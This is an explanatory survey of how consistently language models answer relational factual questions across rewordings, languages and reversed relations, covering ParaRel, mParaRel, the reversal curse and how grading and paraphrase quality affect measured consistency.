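# Logical and paraphrase consistency of relational knowledge in language models

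## Relational facts and what consistency means

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict text. It picks up facts during training, and people now routinely ask it for them. Researchers who study consistency examine whether a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded, and whether its answers to different questions can all be true at once.

A user can ask a language model for the capital of Wales directly ("What is the capital of Wales?") or in different words ("Which city is Wales's capital?"). The user can also reverse the question ("Cardiff is the capital of which country?") or negate it ("Is it true that Cardiff is not the capital of Wales?"). Anyone who knows that Cardiff is the capital of Wales can answer all four. A language model may answer the first correctly and get the third wrong, or contradict itself by answering "Cardiff" to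 the first and "yes" to the last.

Computer scientists write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Wales, capital, Cardiff). A set of triples makes up a knowledge graph, in which every entity is a node and every relation is a labelled link from subject to object. The largest public example is Wikidata, which volunteers maintain. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports that it contains 1.62 billion statements about 113 million entities. In a graph, all four questions about Wales concern the same link. The first two ask for its object, the third asks for its subject, and the fourth asks whether the link exists. If a database stores the link once and its software maps two wordings of a question to the same query, both wordings get the same answer, whereas a language model may answer Cardiff to one and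 Swansea to the other.

A model's answers, its beliefs and the truth of those beliefs are easy to confuse. An answer is the text that a model returns to one prompt. A belief is a statement that the model affirms under a stated elicitation, which consists of the wording, the language, the sampling settings and the rule for reading the output. The term "belief" implies nothing about inner experience, and whether a belief is true depends on the world, not on the model.

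### How a model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a whole text is then the product of the steps:

$$p(w_1, \dots, w_N) = \prod_t p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

To write an answer, the software picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It can always pick the most probable token, or it can draw at random from the distribution. When it draws at random, a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens.

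Early research on factual knowledge mostly used masked language models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. These models predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, so researchers query them with a gap to fill, such as "Dante was born in ____." The answer is a single token, and researchers can read off the probability of every alternative. Chat models predict the next token and are further trained on instructions and conversations. They reply in free text, which is more natural for users, but researchers then need a rule for deciding which answer a reply contains.

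A chat model can also write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. This reasoning becomes part of the model's input, so the final answer is based on different text than a direct reply would be. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) let models reason for a while, then elicited a judgement in separate copies of the text up to that point. The judgements shifted meaningfully over the course of the reasoning. A description of an elicitation is therefore incomplete unless it states whether the model reasoned first.

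The model runs a separate calculation on each wording of a fact, and this need not involve anything like looking up a triple. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) point out in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* that nothing in the training explicitly pushes the results for two wordings to agree.

### Language models as knowledge bases

The question took its present form in 2019, when *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues) proposed that a language model might serve as a knowledge base. A conventional knowledge base needs a fixed list of relations and a chain of extraction software that accumulates errors. A language model needs neither, and anyone can query it in ordinary sentences.

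Their test, LAMA (short for "language model analysis"), uses triples that other projects had collected. The largest part contains about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, covering 41 relations. For each relation, the researchers wrote one template by hand, such as "[subject] was born in [object]". They filled in the subject, left the object blank, and had the model rank about 21,000 candidate words for the blank. The model scored a point if it ranked the correct object first. The test included only objects that were a single token.

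BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, ranked the right object first for 32.3% of the Wikidata facts. A conventional extraction system scored 33.8%, but the researchers helped it by giving it sentences that express the facts and a generous method for matching names. BERT-large's accuracy varied widely by type of relation. It reached 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as "capital of", 34.2% where many subjects share an object, and 24.3% where subjects and objects can both have several partners.

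Petroni and colleagues counted a fact as known if the model correctly filled the gap in a sentence expressing it. They used one sentence template per relation. They knew that another template could give higher or lower scores, and argued that their scores are a lower bound on what the model knows. They added that a conventional database is just as sensitive to wording, since one that stores a relation as "works-for" has zero accuracy when the user types "is-working-for".

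The lower-bound argument holds if the aim is to find out how much information the model contains. The database analogy is weaker, because a database with no entry for "is-working-for" returns nothing, and the user notices. BERT always ranks some word first, so a poorly suited wording produces a different employer with no sign of an error. Elazar and colleagues list the inability to return no answer among the properties that separate these models from real knowledge bases. According to the review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), other researchers found further problems with the test: BERT's accuracy fell steeply when they added irrelevant statements or negations to the prompts, and some of its correct answers were guesses from shallow cues in the words.

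Petroni and colleagues made a first check of how much wording affects a model's predictions. For up to 100 facts per relation, they took ten Wikipedia sentences that mention the fact, blanked out the object in each, and compared how highly the model ranked the correct object. BERT's ranks varied less than those of most of the other models. But BERT had trained on Wikipedia and may have seen those very sentences, so its steadier ranks could reflect memory of the text rather than a stable grasp of the fact. ParaRel, the set of paraphrases that Elazar and colleagues built two years later, tests consistency across wordings more directly.

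A proposal from AI safety also depends on the answer. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger described "microscope AI", an idea he attributed to the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. People would train a model to predict data, look inside it to find out what it has learned, and act on that knowledge themselves, instead of deploying an AI agent that acts in the world. By Hubinger's account, Olah doubted that this could compete with agents. If a model gives conflicting answers about Wales depending on the question, people may find no single body of knowledge inside it, unless its internals are more consistent than its answers.

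### What counts as a belief

Both proposals assume that there is something definite that the model holds. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what that would take.

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a behavioural definition of belief close to one by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Under this definition, a model believes a statement if it consistently outputs that statement, or text to the same effect, when asked directly. A model that names Cardiff as the Welsh capital when asked in one wording and Swansea when asked in another would therefore have no belief about the capital, so its beliefs about it could not be inconsistent. Defining belief relative to a particular way of asking avoids this problem, but it means that one model can hold contradictory beliefs under different elicitations.

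A stricter view of knowledge requires belief inside the model. *Are language models rational?* (2024) treats knowledge as belief that is true and especially well supported, and warns that people may learn about the world from a model that only stores the information, without any internal state that amounts to belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for an internal representation to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. By that standard, a model's answers alone could not settle whether it has a belief.

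Smolin and Wilder take an approach between the two. They gave models the same case under 16 different prompts, some asking for a probability and some for a decision or a bet, and assumed that a single hidden number between 0 and 1 underlies all the responses. If so, an observer who infers the number from some of the responses should be able to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, but they were much less accurate for weaker models. So a fairly stable belief can underlie answers that vary on the surface. However, the cases were uncertain yes-or-no judgements (whether to test a patient for kidney disease, who the werewolf is in a party game, how a social science experiment came out). Results may differ for birthplaces and capitals, because the model has to pick one name out of thousands.

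### When two answers contradict each other

A single-answer relation allows only one correct object per subject. Place of birth is the standard example. If $r$ is such a relation, then $(s, r, o_1)$ and $(s, r, o_2)$ cannot both be true when $o_1$ and $o_2$ are different places. If a model outputs Florence as Dante's birthplace for one wording of a prompt and Rome for another, its answers contradict each other, and we can tell this without knowing where Dante was born.

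A many-answer relation allows several correct answers. Elazar and colleagues give the example of Greece, which borders both Albania and Bulgaria, so a model that names one and then the other has made no mistake. For this reason they measure consistency only on single-answer relations. One of their examples also shows that a model can be wrong without contradicting itself. They asked BERT-large for a neighbour of Albania in three wordings and got Greece, Turkey and Kosovo. Turkey is wrong, but the three answers do not conflict, since a country could border all three. A contradiction would need a different question, such as one that asks for the complete list of neighbours.

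Whether a relation gives one answer or several also depends on the direction in which it is read. A person has one birthplace, but many people are born in the same city, so "Who was born in Florence?" has many right answers. The "capital" relation nearly always gives one answer in either direction. Some relations give one answer only for a given date. For example, a footballer plays for one club now but played for others before.

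Even for a single-answer relation, two different answers need not conflict. Elazar and colleagues note that naming two cities as someone's birthplace is a contradiction, while naming a city and the country it lies in is not. A program that only compares strings will miss this difference. In the LAMA results, BERT-large ranked Manila first and the Philippines second as the place where *The Sharon Cuneta Show* originated. The reference answer was the Philippines, so the top answer counted as wrong, although Manila is in the Philippines. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ____", it ranked "dogs" above "dog", which also counted as wrong. Any measure of consistency depends on similar decisions about which answers count as the same, and a strict rule will report contradictions where a reader would see none.

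### Consistency, accuracy, repeatability and confidence

*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveys the work since 2019 and finds no agreed definition of "consistency", and some definitions that contradict each other. Two definitions are enough for relational facts. Paraphrase consistency means giving the same answer to questions that ask for the same fact in different words, as the first two questions about Wales do. Logical consistency means giving answers that can all be true together under stated rules about the relations. The reversed and negated questions test logical consistency.

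Neither kind of consistency requires the answers to be right. Elazar and colleagues asked BERT-large in three wordings which company created Yahoo! Messenger, and it answered Microsoft each time, which is perfectly consistent but wrong. They also scored a baseline that ignores the subject and always names the most common object for the relation. It was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate.

*Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs* (2025) notes that accurate answers are consistent with each other, so inconsistent answers cannot all be accurate. For relations with only one correct answer, this gives a lower bound on the error rate. If two wordings give conflicting answers on a share $d$ of the questions, at least one answer is wrong in each of those cases. The error rates of the two wordings therefore add up to at least $d$, and the less accurate wording has an error rate of at least $d/2$. For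 example, a conflict rate of 40% means that at least one wording has an error rate of 20% or more, and this can be established without checking any answers against a reference work.

Some studies compare whether answers are correct instead of comparing the answers themselves. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) checks the same fact in a short answer and a long one, and counts the pair as aligned if both are right or both are wrong. A model that gives two different wrong birthplaces is therefore aligned, though it is inconsistent by the measure of Elazar and colleagues. The paper adds a signed score to distinguish the two kinds of alignment, with +1 for both right, −1 for both wrong and 0 for a mismatch.

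Repeatability is the degree to which a model gives the same answer to an identical prompt. Hu and colleagues, who extracted a large knowledge graph from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, used the same prompt 100 times to request triples about the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The model returned about 21 triples in 52 of the runs and about 38 in another 32. The 52 shorter lists had an average overlap of 0.67, counting only exact matches, and some of the differences were only in phrasing. Omitting a triple also does not deny it, so low repeatability of this kind does not prove that the model contradicts itself. Software that always picks the most probable token should return the same text to the same prompt every time, but its answer can still change when the prompt is reworded. Novikova and colleagues warn that sampling at high temperature can exaggerate inconsistency because it brings out tokens the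 model would not normally produce. A test that rewords the question and samples at random at the same time mixes the effects of wording and sampling.

Finally, confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its answer. Petroni and colleagues found that when BERT-large gave its first choice a high probability, the choice was often correct. Confidence can also suggest where an answer is fragile. When asked for the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, the model gave Rome and Florence (the right answer) the same log probability to one decimal place, −1.8, which is about 17% each if the logarithm is natural. A small change of wording could plausibly change which city it ranks first. But a model can also be both confident and inconsistent, for example if it gives Rome a probability of 90% in one wording and Florence 90% in another.

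Tests that use a model's confidence to determine what it knows are sensitive to the form of the prompt. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (2025) applied one such test, based on token probabilities, to Meta's Llama-3.1-70B on multiple-choice exam questions. Adding extra spaces to the prompt left the test's result unchanged for 97% of the questions, but for most of these the result was that the model could answer. The sets of questions it supposedly could not answer, before and after the change, had an overlap of only 0.65, where 1 would mean identical sets.

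## Answers to the same question in different words

The simplest test of consistency is to ask for one fact several times in different words and count how often the answers agree. Elazar and colleagues built an early test of this kind, ParaRel, in 2021. Later studies have changed the models, the questions and the way of comparing answers, but many keep ParaRel's basic design.

### How ParaRel works

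The researchers started from the hand-written templates in LAMA, one per relation. They added paraphrases from an earlier automatic collection, from a search of Wikipedia sentences and from their own knowledge of English, and two further experts corrected the list. This produced 328 templates for 38 relations, with 2 to 20 per relation and an average of 8.63. Graduate students judged 156 pairs of filled-in templates and accepted 95.5% of them as paraphrases. The researchers call the templates quasi-paraphrases, meaning that they are close enough for practical use but not strictly equivalent.

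Two of the templates are "[subject] originally aired on ____" and "[subject] premiered on ____". A masked model could complete either one with "tv", which is sensible English but does not name a network. The researchers therefore let the model choose only among the objects listed for that relation in the data. For place of birth, it had to choose from a list of places such as Paris, London and Tokyo. This is easier than choosing from the whole vocabulary, so a low score is more telling.

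The model then answers every template for every subject. With $n$ templates there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of wordings, and the consistency of a relation is the share of pairs with the same answer, averaged over its set of facts $D$:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{k<l} \mathbf{1}[a_k(d) = a_l(d)]$$

Here $a_k(d)$ is the answer to template $k$ for fact $d$, and the bracket equals 1 if the two answers are the same and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model answers four wordings of a question about *Seinfeld* with NBC, NBC, ABC and NBC. The three NBC answers form three matching pairs out of six, so consistency is 50%.

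Elazar and colleagues also report a stricter score, which counts a fact as correct only if the model gives the right object for every wording. *Seinfeld* ran on NBC, so the model in the example was right for three of the four wordings, but the fact does not count as correct under the stricter score. An ordinary accuracy score would count it as correct if the original LAMA template was among those three.

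The pairwise score falls quickly when a few answers differ from the rest. With eight wordings, one differing answer leaves 21 of 28 pairs in agreement (75%), and two that also differ from each other leave 15 (54%). A score near 60% can therefore come from a model that gives its most common answer to six or seven of the eight wordings. The all-wordings score tends to fall as wordings are added, so scores from tests with different numbers of wordings are not directly comparable. If a model had an independent 95% chance of being right on each wording, it would be right on both of two wordings 90% of the time, but on all of nine only 63% of the time.

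### What ParaRel found in 2021

BERT-large was right on 48.1% of facts with the original template, 65.7% in at least one wording, and 29.5% in every wording. Estimates of its knowledge could therefore range from 30% to 66% of facts, depending on how many wordings it had to get right. Its consistency was 61.1%, the highest of the seven models tested. All these figures are averages over relations.

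Consistency varied widely between relations. BERT-large's was 92% on "capital of" and 44% on "owned by". A plausible reason is that companies change owners more often than countries change capitals, so the training text may name several owners for the same company. Even when two templates shared their vocabulary and sentence structure and differed only in something like tense or word order, the answers agreed in only 78.7% of cases.

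BERT-large was more consistent on facts it could retrieve, though about a third of answer pairs still disagreed. On facts it got right in at least one wording, 65.2% of pairs agreed, compared with 48.1% on facts it never got right. Part of this gap arises because two correct answers always agree.

The baseline that always names the most common object never changes its answer, and it is right in every wording for 23.1% of facts. BERT-large beat that by only six percentage points, and RoBERTa-base, a similar model from Facebook, scored lower than the baseline, at 16.4%.

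### Larger models and retrieval

Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, asked whether larger models or access to documents would solve the problem. They first removed cases from ParaRel where a subject had two objects for a relation that was supposed to have one. For example, ParaRel listed the SNES-CD, a games console, as a product of both Sony and Nintendo. They also removed the whole relation "official language". The resulting dataset, ParaRel*, has 30 relations and 21,830 facts.

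They ran it on LLaMA, a family of models that Meta released in 2023. Consistency rose from 67% with 7 billion parameters to 71% with 65 billion, about one percentage point per doubling in size. The share of facts the models got right in every wording rose from 36% to 43%.

Retrieval had a much larger effect. The model Atlas fetches passages before it answers, and in this test it fetched 20 from Wikipedia per question. The smaller Atlas, with 330 million parameters, reached 74% consistency, more than LLaMA-65B, which is roughly 200 times as large. Without retrieval, the smaller Atlas fell to 60%. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of retrieval because Atlas had not learned to work without passages, but BERT-large, which is about the same size and needs no passages, also scored 60%.

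Retrieval made Atlas much better at answering questions in their original wording, but many of its correct answers still depended on the phrasing. With retrieval, it got 80% of facts right in the original wording, but only 42% consistently right across all wordings. This 38-point gap is twice as wide as BERT-large's on the same data.

Hagström and colleagues also found that three features of the test affected measured consistency. In 12 of the 30 relations, the permitted answers overlap in meaning. For example, the list for place of birth includes both Glasgow and Scotland. Some templates produce clumsy English, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh", and some subjects contain their own answer, such as "Nokia N9".

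### Comparing answers in free text

Chat models answer in free text rather than choosing from a list, so they can give the same answer in different words. A model asked where Dante was born may reply "Florence" to one wording of the question and "He was born in Florence, in what is now Italy" to another. A researcher can strip punctuation and compare the strings, but this treats the two replies as different. Alternatively, a program can reduce each reply to a standard name before comparing them, or a second language model can judge whether each reply matches a reference answer.

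Using a judge can change what a study measures. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had four judge models label each factual answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They accepted a label only if at least three judges agreed, including both OpenAI judges. They then compared the labels across wordings, not the answers. Two different wrong birthplaces therefore count as agreement, although ParaRel would count them as a contradiction. If a model gives a wrong birthplace for one wording and "I don't know" for another, that counts as disagreement even though the two responses don't contradict each other. For mathematics problems, the researchers also ran a version that treats different wrong numbers as different answers, which is closer to ParaRel's measure.

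### Chat and reasoning models

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3. Their factual questions came from SimpleQA, whose questions are short and difficult, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. They used GPT-4.1-mini to reword the questions. They discarded rewordings that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, or that either GPT-4.1-mini or a separate inference model classified as different in meaning. They turned off random sampling so that differences between answers would come from the wording.

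Overall accuracy hardly changed. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of SimpleQA questions correctly in the original wording and 38.4% by majority vote across wordings. However, the majority label differed from the original one for 13.9% of the questions. Accuracy stayed nearly the same because 11.3% of the originally correct answers (4.3% of all questions) were no longer correct, while 7.2% of the rest (4.4% of all questions) became correct. The remaining changes, about 5% of all questions, were between a wrong answer and no answer.

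The share of questions that a model gets right in every wording is much lower than its ordinary accuracy:

| Model | SimpleQA, original wording | SimpleQA, every wording | TruthfulQA, original wording | TruthfulQA, every wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.1% | 2.1% | 52.3% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 7.6% | 56.6% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 25.0% | 76.3% | 58.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 4.2% | 1.6% | 65.2% | 44.1% |
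| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning first | 3.8% | 0.8% | 81.8% | 69.8% |

Reasoning before answering made the Qwen models more accurate and more consistent on average across two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, the share of the 32B model's correct answers that received a different label under some other wording fell from 31.6% to 14.2%. The results were mostly the opposite on SimpleQA, where reasoning raised the share of questions whose majority label differed from the original for four of the six model sizes. For the 32B model, that share rose from 15.0% to 20.5%. This is likely because a model can use reasoning to avoid a misconception but cannot work out an obscure date or name it never learned.

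Multiple-choice questions make answers easier to compare. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models picked at least two different options in 15% to 30% of cases when the researchers reworded benchmark questions. Some of the most consistent models were also among the less accurate.

In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) built a harder multiple-choice test from existing exam and common-sense questions. Each question appears in three wordings, the original and rewrites by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the options in eight random orders. Choi kept only the questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in all eight orders for just one or two of the three wordings. Of 13,068 general-knowledge questions, 3,134 (24%) qualified. The score is the negative base-2 logarithm of the average standard deviation in accuracy across the three wordings.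 Converted back from these scores, the average standard deviation on general-knowledge questions was 22 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 10 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Choi selected questions on which Llama-3.1-8B was inconsistent, so these figures are not estimates for ordinary questions, and they put that model at a disadvantage in any comparison. On the mathematics questions, Mistral-7B varied less than Llama-3.1-8B (15 points against 26) but was right only 34% of the time, against 74%. As with ParaRel's baseline, a model can score well on consistency by being wrong in every wording.

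*Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5, the most recent OpenAI model in these studies. The researchers trained a small model to reword questions in ways that kept their meaning but provoked wrong answers. Its instructions suggested double negatives, nested clauses and archaic phrasing. The researchers used only questions that the tested model had answered correctly in the original wording, and counted a failure only if a judge model found the new wording equivalent and the answer was wrong. In two of the three datasets, SimpleQuestions and PopQA, each question asks for a single triple.

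| Model | SimpleQuestions, one / five rewordings | PopQA, one / five rewordings | TruthfulQA, one / five rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.8% / 71.1% | 36.5% / 80.9% | 55.1% / 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.1% / 50.3% | 49.8% / 65.4% | 41.9% / 55.2% |
| GPT-5 | 9.9% / 26.0% | 8.3% / 17.6% | 6.2% / 14.6% |

The first number in each cell is the share of known facts that the model got wrong after one rewording, and the second is the share it got wrong after at least one of five. GPT-5 was far more stable than the others, but on SimpleQuestions it still got 26% of known facts wrong after at least one of the five rewordings. These errors clustered on particular questions. If each rewording had an independent 9.9% chance of causing an error, the share would have been about 41%.

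These rates come from deliberately awkward questions, and a typical user would cause fewer errors. But Yu and colleagues trained the generator against a small Qwen model, so its rewordings were not aimed at GPT-5's weaknesses. They also ran a separate test with plainer rewordings, in which Qwen3-8B itself wrote up to eight versions of each SimpleQuestions item and tended to stay close to the original. It answered 24.5% of the versions correctly, but it got every version right for only 10.8% of questions and at least one right for 40.8%. The answers of a model of this size are therefore unstable even without unusual phrasing.

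A fact can also be requested as part of a longer query. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* tested this with 3,000 facts from Wikipedia. Sixteen open models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, answered each question alone and then as one of five in a combined query. The two answers were either both right or both wrong for roughly 73% to 78% of facts in nearly every model, and both were wrong more often than both were right. In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% on the first fact requested to 30.1% on the fifth.

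The paper also describes momentum, with accuracy at 57% after four correct facts in a row and 24% after three errors in a row. The authors interpret this as successes and errors reinforcing themselves. However, half the topics came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed, so a run of correct answers may only indicate that the topic is well known and the next fact would be easy anyway.

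The newest OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models tested in these studies are GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. GPT-5 was tested only on the provocative rewordings, so these studies don't measure how often it changes its answer when a question is rephrased in an ordinary way.

### How much of the inconsistency comes from the tests

A model can look inconsistent when it is not, either because the grader marks a correct answer wrong for its form or because the "paraphrase" differs slightly in meaning from the original question.

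Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that grading accounts for much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They graded the same tasks both by traditional fixed rules, such as extracting a letter from the reply or comparing the probabilities of the options, and with a judge model that graded replies by their meaning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the fixed rules, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a percentage point. The judge also made the ranking of the four open models more stable, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

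This is strong evidence that rigid grading can create large swings in benchmark scores. But the templates varied the instructions and the answer format, not the question, so the experiment does not cover the rewordings that ParaRel or Faghih and colleagues used. An average score can also stay stable while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, as GPT-4.1's did on SimpleQA.

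For each of six benchmarks, human annotators in the study by Hua and colleagues marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. GPT-4.1-mini's answers were all right or all wrong for 88% of the SimpleQA questions, and the same was true of 73% of questions across the six benchmarks. Hua and colleagues take these rates as a sign that templates have minimal impact. However, correctness still varied for 27% of the questions, even though humans did the grading and the questions themselves did not change. Most of the agreement on SimpleQA probably comes from questions that the model always gets wrong, since Faghih and colleagues found GPT-4.1-mini right on only about 16% of their SimpleQA questions. The 12% with mixed results is only six questions, but that is large compared with the number that the model could have got right every time.

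Some of the measured inconsistency may come from mistakes by the judge models. In the comparison of short and long answers, the judge agreed with a human annotator on 92.0% of short answers and 94.8% of long ones. If every disagreement was the judge's error, and the errors in the two formats were independent, about 12% of the pairs that really match would appear not to. A measured mismatch of 25% would then correspond to a true rate of about 17%, so judge error would account for about a third of the mismatch. Yu and colleagues instead graded PopQA by exact match, which counts a correct answer in an unexpected form as an error. This may be one reason why DeepSeek-R1's failure rate was higher on PopQA than on the other two sets.

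Bad paraphrases are harder to rule out. When Faghih and colleagues showed pairs of questions to human annotators, the annotators judged that 96.9% of the SimpleQA rewordings asked exactly the same thing. At that rate, if errors are independent, about 22% of questions would have at least one bad rewording among their eight. Bad rewordings could therefore explain some of the 29.7% of SimpleQA questions for which GPT-4.1 produced more than one label. They affect the majority-vote figure of 13.9% less, because one bad rewording in eight can rarely change the majority.

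The researchers also repeated their analysis of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using only rewordings that GPT-5 agreed were equivalent to the original. They conclude that the pattern stayed the same, and for weak models it did. The share of questions where Llama-3-8B's majority answer differed from its original one went from 13.7% to 13.1%. But the share fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1, and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. When a model rarely changes its answer, faulty rewordings account for a larger share of its apparent changes.

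The same concern applies to GPT-5's results. On TruthfulQA, the main judge accepted 87.5% of the provocative rewordings as equivalent, while human annotators accepted 83% in a sample of 100 questions. The sample is too small to settle whether the judge was too lenient. If the judge wrongly accepted four or five rewordings in every hundred, they could account for much of GPT-5's 6.2% failure rate on that dataset, but not for DeepSeek-R1's 41.9%.

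The same objection applies to some ParaRel templates, but models often give wrong answers that it cannot explain. BERT-large completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in ____" with Amsterdam, which is correct, and "Adriaan Pauw is native to ____" with Madagascar. A country is a natural answer to the second template, so a change from Amsterdam to the Netherlands would reflect a flaw in the test, but Madagascar is wrong however the template is read.

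### Changing the language

Translation is the hardest kind of rewording for a model, because a translated question shares almost no words with the original apart from names, and the training data may contain the fact in only one of the two languages.

Fierro and Søgaard (2022) translated ParaRel to create mParaRel, which covers English and 45 other languages. They tested multilingual versions of BERT and RoBERTa and found them inconsistent in English and even more inconsistent in the other languages. The consistency scores compare wordings within each language, so a model could score well in both English and Welsh while giving different answers to the same question in the two languages.

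Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, compared languages directly. The model ranks the same $N$ candidate answers in each language, and the measure compares the two rankings from the top down. If $A_j$ and $B_j$ are the top $j$ candidates in the two languages, the score for one question is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j \frac{|A_j \cap B_j|}{j}, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{N-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{N-k}}$$

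The weights fall steeply, so the first choice matters most. With three candidates, they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose the English ranking is Cardiff, Swansea, Newport. A Welsh ranking of Cardiff, Newport, Swansea scores 0.88, while Swansea, Cardiff, Newport scores 0.33. The researchers found that larger models were more accurate in most languages but not more consistent across languages.

This measure treats the two languages alike, and a model that makes the same mistakes in both gets a high score. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) avoids this with a one-way measure, the share of claims judged correctly in English that the model also judges correctly in the other language. The test has 1,500 true and false claims from 18 relations, and each false claim differs from a true one only in its object. The one-way measure leaves out claims that a model judges correctly only in the other language.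 And since each claim is either true or false, a model that guessed at random in the other language would still score about 50%.

*PolyFact* (2026) has the same facts in twelve languages, including English, German, Swahili and Bengali, and reports accuracy for each. This makes the accuracies comparable, but a model can have the same accuracy in two languages and still give different answers. With 60% accuracy in each, it could be correct in both languages on as few as 20% of the facts.

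For free text, *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) compares whole distributions of answers. Four models, among them Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, answered each question 20 times with random sampling and varied templates. A program converted the answers to standard English names, and the researchers calculated how far apart the distributions $P$ and $Q$ for two languages were:

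$$\text{distance}(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(Q \,\|\, M)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. With base-2 logarithms, the distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If a model always answers Florence in English but splits evenly between Florence and Rome in Bulgarian, the distance is 0.56. The paper concludes that the models' factual behaviour across languages is "systematically unstable". Part of this distance comes from the sampling and the varied templates, since two batches of 20 answers in the same language would also differ somewhat. Comparing the distance between languages with the distance between two such batches would show how much of the instability is due to language.

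Some questions may not need the same answer in every language. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) describes a disagreement in medical research. Some researchers hold that a medical question has the same correct answer in every language, and others that the answer should fit the place and culture of the person asking. Many translated benchmarks are based on the first view, with no argument given for it. One uses the answers of Spanish physicians as the standard for every language, and its developers consulted no doctors elsewhere. Most relational facts, such as a person's birthplace, do not depend on who is asking, so if a model's answer changes between languages, it is wrong in at least one of them.

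## Inverse and symmetric relations

ParaRel's paraphrases reword a question but still give the subject and ask for the object. A question can also give the object and ask for the subject, like the one that gives Cardiff and asks for the country. Some relations have a different name in reverse. For example, "child of" is the inverse of "parent of". A symmetric relation, such as "spouse of", has the same name in both directions.

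A language model that learns "A is B" from text in which A always comes before B often cannot produce A when a question mentions only B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) described and named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*.

### The experiments of 2023

For their first experiment, Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent people and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, director of *A Journey Through Time*. Because the people were fictional, the tested models' training data could not have included them. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, by training it further on a small amount of new text. For 30 of the people, every sentence put the name before the description, and for another 30, the description came first. Each of these facts appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept its order. A third set of 30 facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents,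 so that the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed.

The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, then answered newly worded questions about the first two sets. The table gives the share of answers that matched exactly:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

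The 50% is partly due to the scoring, since a description is harder to match exactly than a name.

An accuracy of zero could hide partial learning if the correct name had become more probable but not the most probable. The researchers therefore compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set, in three training runs at each of four model sizes. They found no significant difference in any of the 12 runs. Thirty facts per run is a small sample, but the correct name had a lower average log probability than the random one in 11 of the runs. A small GPT-3 trained on more data, with 100 facts per set and 100 paraphrases of each, still got 0% of the reversed questions right.

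The second experiment tested GPT-4 on real people, with no extra training. The researchers took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb and asked GPT-4 who their parents were. It named 79% of the parents, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked it ten times to name a child of each parent, and counted a success if it named the celebrity at least once. It succeeded for 33% of the pairs. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son.

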